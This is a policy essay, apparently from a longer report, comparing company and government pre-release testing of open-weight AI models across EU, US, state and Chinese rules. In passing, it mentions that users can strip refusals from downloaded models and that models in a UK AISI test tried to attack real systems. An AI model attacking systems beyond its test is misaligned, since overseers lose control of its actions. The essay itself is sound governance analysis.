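Such a count would be hard to produce. A company that uses a private copy of a model to find and fix a flaw before anyone exploits it has no incident to report, and may prefer not to disclose the flaw.

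## Whether company testing complements or replaces government oversight

Most misuse of published weights is never discovered, so a government that waited for recorded attacks would usually act too late. It has to rely instead on tests run before release, and therefore on whoever runs those tests.

A test only produces information, while oversight also needs someone who gets the result in time and has the power to delay the release, demand changes or stop it. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot AI planned to release the weights, but neither agency could have made Moonshot wait. A regulator can still order a developer to withdraw a closed model after a bad result, but for an open-weight model that power loses most of its value once the weights are published.

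### The rules in December 2026

| | What developers must do | Government tests | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Evaluate models with systemic risk and reduce the risks | The Commission can evaluate models itself | The Commission can restrict access to the market |
| US federal government | No general duty to test | Voluntary | None under the June 2026 executive order |
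| California and New York | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | None required | None, but the states can impose fines |
| China | Assess and register AI services for the public | Regulators review the service | Regulators can keep a service from the public |

The EU has the broadest powers. Its AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from part of Article 53, which requires developers to document their models. Constantin explains that this exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk. Developers of those models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

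The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was probably below that threshold. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which can do about 10^15 calculations a second in a number format common in training, so the total was at most about 7.6 × 10^24 (2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15). The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it would first have to become aware of the model.

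Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The €15 million matters for young companies that give their weights away, because 3% of their turnover would be a small fine. Restricting market access could lead European hosting companies to drop a dangerous model. The Commission does not approve models before release, but developers must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. This can be well before publication, which gives the Commission a chance to ask questions before the weights are released.

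In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the news site MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). These announcements do not mention Meta, Reflection AI or Amazon, which released the main American open-weight models of autumn 2026, though those companies may have other arrangements with CAISI.

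President Trump added another voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The tests cover only hacking, so a model would not count as covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

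The order rules out compulsory licensing and approval before release, because nothing in its section on frontier models authorises either. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs before Americans can buy them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates similar duties. Neither law exempts open weights, and neither requires a model to pass a government test before release. A young open-weight developer may earn less than the revenue threshold even if its model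 is as capable as those of larger companies.

The federal government may override these state laws. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 that would temporarily displace some state AI laws. It also notes that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress does not appear to have enacted the draft by early December.

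China's main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and an entry in a government register. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers check that a model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, many of them about political content. The measures exempt developers that offer no service to the public in China, so it is unclear whether they cover publishing weights alone. Most large Chinese developers also run public services and have to pass the assessment for those. But the assessment mostly measures refusals, which users can remove from a downloaded copy of the model.

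### Open weights in the White House framework

The June order applies to any model with enough hacking ability, open or closed. Officials distinguished between the two in August, in the framework they wrote to carry out the order. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it did not clearly define either condition. The framework also included a statement that nothing in it restricted open models after their release. A day later, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirmed the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy.

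The exemption may not have lasted. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Nine days later, the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier level, according to a WIRED report relayed by PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

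CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have settled the question publicly since. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it expected Meta, Reflection AI and Amazon to submit the models they released that autumn.

Fortune (2026) reported that some people thought the exemption would help companies trying to catch up by giving them fewer obstacles. The exemption also left out the Chinese releases that worried Washington most. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy dismissed that objection in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026): "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He is right that a voluntary American scheme can't reach Moonshot or Alibaba. But that is no reason to exempt Meta,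 whose open models benefit more from testing before release than its closed ones do.

The claim that open models are less capable doesn't justify the exemption either. Models below the capability threshold wouldn't be reviewed anyway, so the exemption affects only open models above it.

The length of the review was also disputed. An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). In the week after Kimi K3's launch, CAISI and UK AISI completed tests on only one benchmark and one cyber range. CAISI's fuller report on Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after that model's release. Judging by these timelines, 30 days is probably enough for standard hacking tests, but tight for fine-tuning the model as an attacker might and retesting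 it.

Officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. One advantage for open-weight models is that the government would test nearly the same weights that people later download. However, testing this late also makes some problems very expensive to fix. If the tests showed that a model had learned hazardous biology, reliably removing that knowledge could require repeating much of its training.

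### The case for relying on companies

A developer knows its own model best. It knows what was in the training data, keeps unfinished versions of the model, and can fine-tune it with the software used to train it. OpenAI used these advantages when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, and no outside group seems to have published an equally thorough attempt on a model of that size. But a risk assessment also depends on which groups are planning attacks and what is holding them back, and a company usually knows less about this than an intelligence agency.

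Outside testing before release needs the developer's help, even if the law requires the tests, because only the developer is certain to have the weights by then. This is the strongest argument for company testing, but the developer can take part without running the tests itself. Z.ai let vetted security partners try GLM-5.3 before publishing it, and could have given a government the same access.

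Companies can change their tests faster than governments can change the law. When reviewers found a fault in one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks, OpenAI corrected it and retested its models before release. Britain, by contrast, still seems not to have issued the regulations for its legal defence for child-safety testers. But a company can also quickly rewrite an inconvenient threshold. Meta revised its framework in April 2026 and cited a framework with a different name when it released Muse Spark Open six months later.

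The weakest premise is that companies will be careful in order to protect their reputations. Reputation encourages care when the public can trace harm to a product, but investigators rarely identify the open-weight model behind an attack. Even if they do, the company bears only part of the cost. Suppose a release would earn a developer $50 million but has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $500 million, ten times the gain. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company 1% of any damage, its own expected loss is only $5 million, so it can still expect to profit from the release.

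In this example, the company could run excellent tests, without hiding or misreading any results, and still make a decision that is bad for everyone else. Better testing alone can't fix this conflict of interest, because the company and the public disagree about how much risk is acceptable, not about its size.

The conflict can also affect the tests, since the same company designs them and decides what to publish. OpenAI kept its criteria for High biological capability private, while Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but no hacking results. Because of such omissions, outsiders often can't check a company's conclusion that its model was safe to release, though neither omission proves that the company had something to hide.

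Uneven testing weakens the case for self-regulation even more, because attackers can choose the least careful developer's model. Suppose ten companies can publish a model of a certain ability, and each independently has a 90% chance of testing it properly. The chance that all ten do so is about 35% (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A published example of good testing, such as OpenAI's for gpt-oss, helps companies that want to follow it but does not bind the others.

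Still, some companies have held models back to their own disadvantage. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, and Meta kept Muse Wonder closed partly for security reasons. These decisions show that company testing can influence a release, but they depended on managers who might decide differently when a competitor is about to overtake their company.

### What the industry has asked for

The open-weight industry has campaigned mainly against restrictions. In a letter of 24 July 2026, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google urged American policymakers not to limit open weights prematurely. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*. The signatories argued that open models save users the expense of training their own and give them more control over their data, but conceded that developers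 may have little oversight of how others reuse the weights.

Three days later, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* (Kelley, 2026) reported the founding of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants to strengthen industry support for continued access to open models.

People can want access to open models and also want governments to test them. A compulsory test would delay a safe model's release by some weeks, but the model would be just as free to download afterwards. The signatories could reasonably reply that requiring a passing score is itself a restriction, and that it would be "premature" to base one on benchmarks as imprecise as today's. That is a stronger objection to automatic bans than to testing.

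Some developers of closed models now ask for more outside control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued for a federal framework built on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a risk is under control. Both companies compete with open-weight developers, and a small open-weight developer could struggle to meet rules that a large closed company can meet easily. The proposals may be both sincere and commercially convenient, so legislators should judge them by what they would require of each kind of developer.

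### The case for government testing

A government agency earns nothing from a model's release, so it has less reason than the company to choose easy tests. Its results are most useful when its mistakes differ from the company's. Suppose each tester misses a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the agency repeats the company's benchmark with the same tools, the two will tend to miss the same models, and the chance that both miss a dangerous model may stay close to 30%.

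Extra tests can also block safe models. If two testers each wrongly fail a safe model 10% of the time, independently of each other, and either can block a release, about 19% of safe models would fail (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). A government would need an appeal or a retest to avoid holding back useful models by mistake.

Agencies can also use classified intelligence to test models against methods that real attackers have used. CAISI tests the models of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Outsiders have to trust the results of classified tests, as they do with any private benchmark.

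Keeping the test questions secret is much easier to justify than keeping the rules secret. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House shared its framework only with the companies taking part. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen left- and right-leaning organisations had asked it to publish the document. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Developers who haven't seen the thresholds can't prepare for them. The White House could publish what makes a model "covered", who decides and how long a review lasts, without revealing any hacking tasks.

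When one agency tests many models with the same tools, people can also compare the results, as with the 35 models in CAISI's DeepSeek V4 Pro report. Company model cards seldom allow such comparisons. Government testing loses some of this advantage whenever agencies switch to new tests.

Government testers can be independent of companies and still be subject to political pressure. CAISI renegotiated its agreements to fit one administration's priorities, and a later administration could do the same. The June order commits the government to American "global AI dominance", and the Department of Energy runs a programme to promote open-weight models. A government that wants American open models to succeed has a reason to want them to pass its tests. CAISI's published reports on particular open-weight models focus on Chinese ones. It may have tested American ones privately, but the public can't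 see whether it holds both to the same standard.

Governments also seem short of specialists. The June order gave federal personnel officials 60 days to widen the hiring routes for cybersecurity experts. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a biological capability test of a named open-weight language model, and most of their reports on open models came out weeks after release. Secrecy could explain some of these gaps, but a law that required tests of every frontier release would need more staff than these reports did. Government testers can also make serious mistakes, as when models in a UK AISI test tried to attack real systems.

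Foreign developers remain the largest gap in government oversight. American and British agencies can test a Chinese model once its weights are public, or earlier through its online service, but they can't order its developer to delay the release. The EU can threaten a foreign company's sales in Europe, but this will influence a company with European customers far more than one that only posts weights for anyone to download.

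### Outside review and accredited assessors

Several proposals would let outsiders judge a company's evidence without requiring a government agency to repeat every test. METR's review of gpt-oss was an early example, but METR could only recommend changes, and OpenAI had approval over what METR published.

In September 2026 OpenAI promised outside assessors access earlier in a model's development. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external experts, set out what the assessors should examine. Constantin describes a system built on safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that can be tested against evidence. Each claim should specify the risks and conditions it covers and the assumptions behind it. A safety case combines such claims and must state the remaining risk. OpenAI wants several assessors to check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff followed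 the conditions they had set.

This format would improve reports on open-weight models because developers would have to be specific about attackers. Knowing that a model refuses hacking requests is little help in judging altered copies. A more useful claim would be that an attacker with $1 million of computing and no unpublished data can't train the model to score above a stated level. An assessor could then question the budget, try a different kind of training or ask what happens when an attacker has $10 million.

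OpenAI also wants assessors to test its safeguards with "grey box" access, which generally means knowing some but not all details of a system. This makes sense for a closed service, since real attackers know even less. Attackers can download an open-weight model's weights, so its assessors need them too, along with enough time and computing power to alter the model.

A government could go further and accredit assessors, and require developers to use one before release. Britain has chosen a version of this for child abuse imagery, in which ministers will authorise particular testers. Accreditation would let the state draw on experts it can't hire and would set a minimum standard of competence.

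It would not by itself make the assessors independent. If developers choose and pay them, a strict assessor risks losing work to a lenient one. A regulator could instead assign an assessor to each model and pay the assessor from a fund that all developers contribute to. The assessor should also report to the regulator and the company at the same time. The delay and redactions that OpenAI wants are reasonable for a report to the public, but a regulator needs the full result before the weights are released.

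### Safe harbours and payments for tested models

Governments can also reward testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, proposes that, in return for protection from antitrust law, AI companies publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a regular schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models.

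The proposal has the advantage of making evaluation a condition of release. Its weakness is that some companies might want their models to fail. The proposal acknowledges that leading companies avoid publishing even older models, partly for fear that competitors will copy them. A company with that fear could fail the evaluation and keep both its model and, depending on the terms, its legal protection. Assessors would then have to watch for developers exaggerating danger as well as hiding it. A fixed schedule also creates pressure to pass a doubtful model on time.

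In the Tech Policy Press piece *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) suggests that the US government publish criteria for performance and safety and promise money, probably tens of billions of dollars, to American developers whose open-weight models meet them. The government would pay only on delivery. Hedlin also wants agencies to prefer secure American open models for some of their own work.

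Payment is gentler than a ban and would help developers that struggle to raise money for models they give away. Its effect on safety would depend almost entirely on the criteria. A developer could meet a target for refusals with a little extra training, which users could undo just as easily. A prize for models that stay below a hacking or biology threshold after skilled testers have tried to alter them would be harder to win and do more for safety. Developers that did not want the money could still release whatever they liked.

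A safe harbour can also protect testers, as Pfefferkorn proposed for child-safety work. This kind seems the easiest to defend because it removes a legal obstacle to finding problems without guaranteeing that a model will pass.

### Duties on hosting services

Governments can still regulate the companies that run a published model for others. A hosting service can check its customers, filter requests and keep records, and a law could require it to do so or to drop models that fail a safety test. Such a law could affect some real attackers, since those in the LAMEHUG and Unit 42 cases used hosted models. The security review in Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is already a private version of such a requirement.

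These duties would work best for very large models. EconoTimes gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, which requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own such equipment, so most would have to rent it or use a host. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights came out in August 2026, would need about 13.5 gigabytes at the same precision and could run on a good home computer, so a hosting law would hardly affect someone using it privately.

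The most capable open models are also among the largest, so duties on hosting companies would cover many of the models that worry governments most. Determined attackers could still rent computing power and run a model themselves, use a host in a country without such rules, or wait for a smaller model to catch up. Strict checks would also burden honest customers and could push some of them to run private copies, where nobody would notice misuse.

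### Who can stop a release

Almost none of these arrangements allow a government to block an open-weight release because of a test result. The American framework is voluntary, and state laws mostly require disclosure. The European Commission comes closest to having this power, provided it acts before the weights are released.

The US government can still restrict models through export law, however. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order that ruled out compulsory approval, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare. The June order's promise did not prevent this because it covers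 only what its own section authorises.

Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open weights only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A licence requirement like Anthropic's, imposed before release, would come close to a ban on publication, since anyone abroad can download a public file. The same requirement imposed a day after release would achieve almost nothing. Such an order would also be a poor substitute for oversight unless the government first tested the model and explained its findings. A company that fears a sudden order without published criteria has a reason to release its weights before officials take an interest.

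A more predictable system would require developers of the most capable open-weight models to share their test results and the weights with a competent outside body some weeks before publication. That body could extend the wait if it found a specific danger, but it would have to give reasons and meet a deadline. If it found nothing in time, the developer could publish. The developer would still do most of the testing, and the outside body would check the parts that the release decision depended on. This would delay every covered release, so it makes sense only for models above a capability threshold. Legislators would have to raise that threshold as equally capable models became public.

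Amodei's proposed power to block risky training would take effect even earlier, before there were any weights to publish or steal. But regulators would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, mostly from the developer's plans and the results of earlier models. For open weights, it is easier to intervene just before publication, because testers can examine the finished model and no public copy has caused harm yet.

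No national system can stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a comparable model. Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate better with China if it had frontier open-weight models, because both governments would then be giving up something similar. Without them, an American proposal to restrict open weights could look like an attempt to damage a Chinese industry. The argument is plausible, but Hedlin's plan would have to manage the risk that each new American model built to strengthen the negotiating position would also be available to attackers. Britain and the United States have already tested Kimi K3 together, so governments can at least share methods. Doing the same with China would require agreement on which results each side would reveal and who would act if a test went badly.
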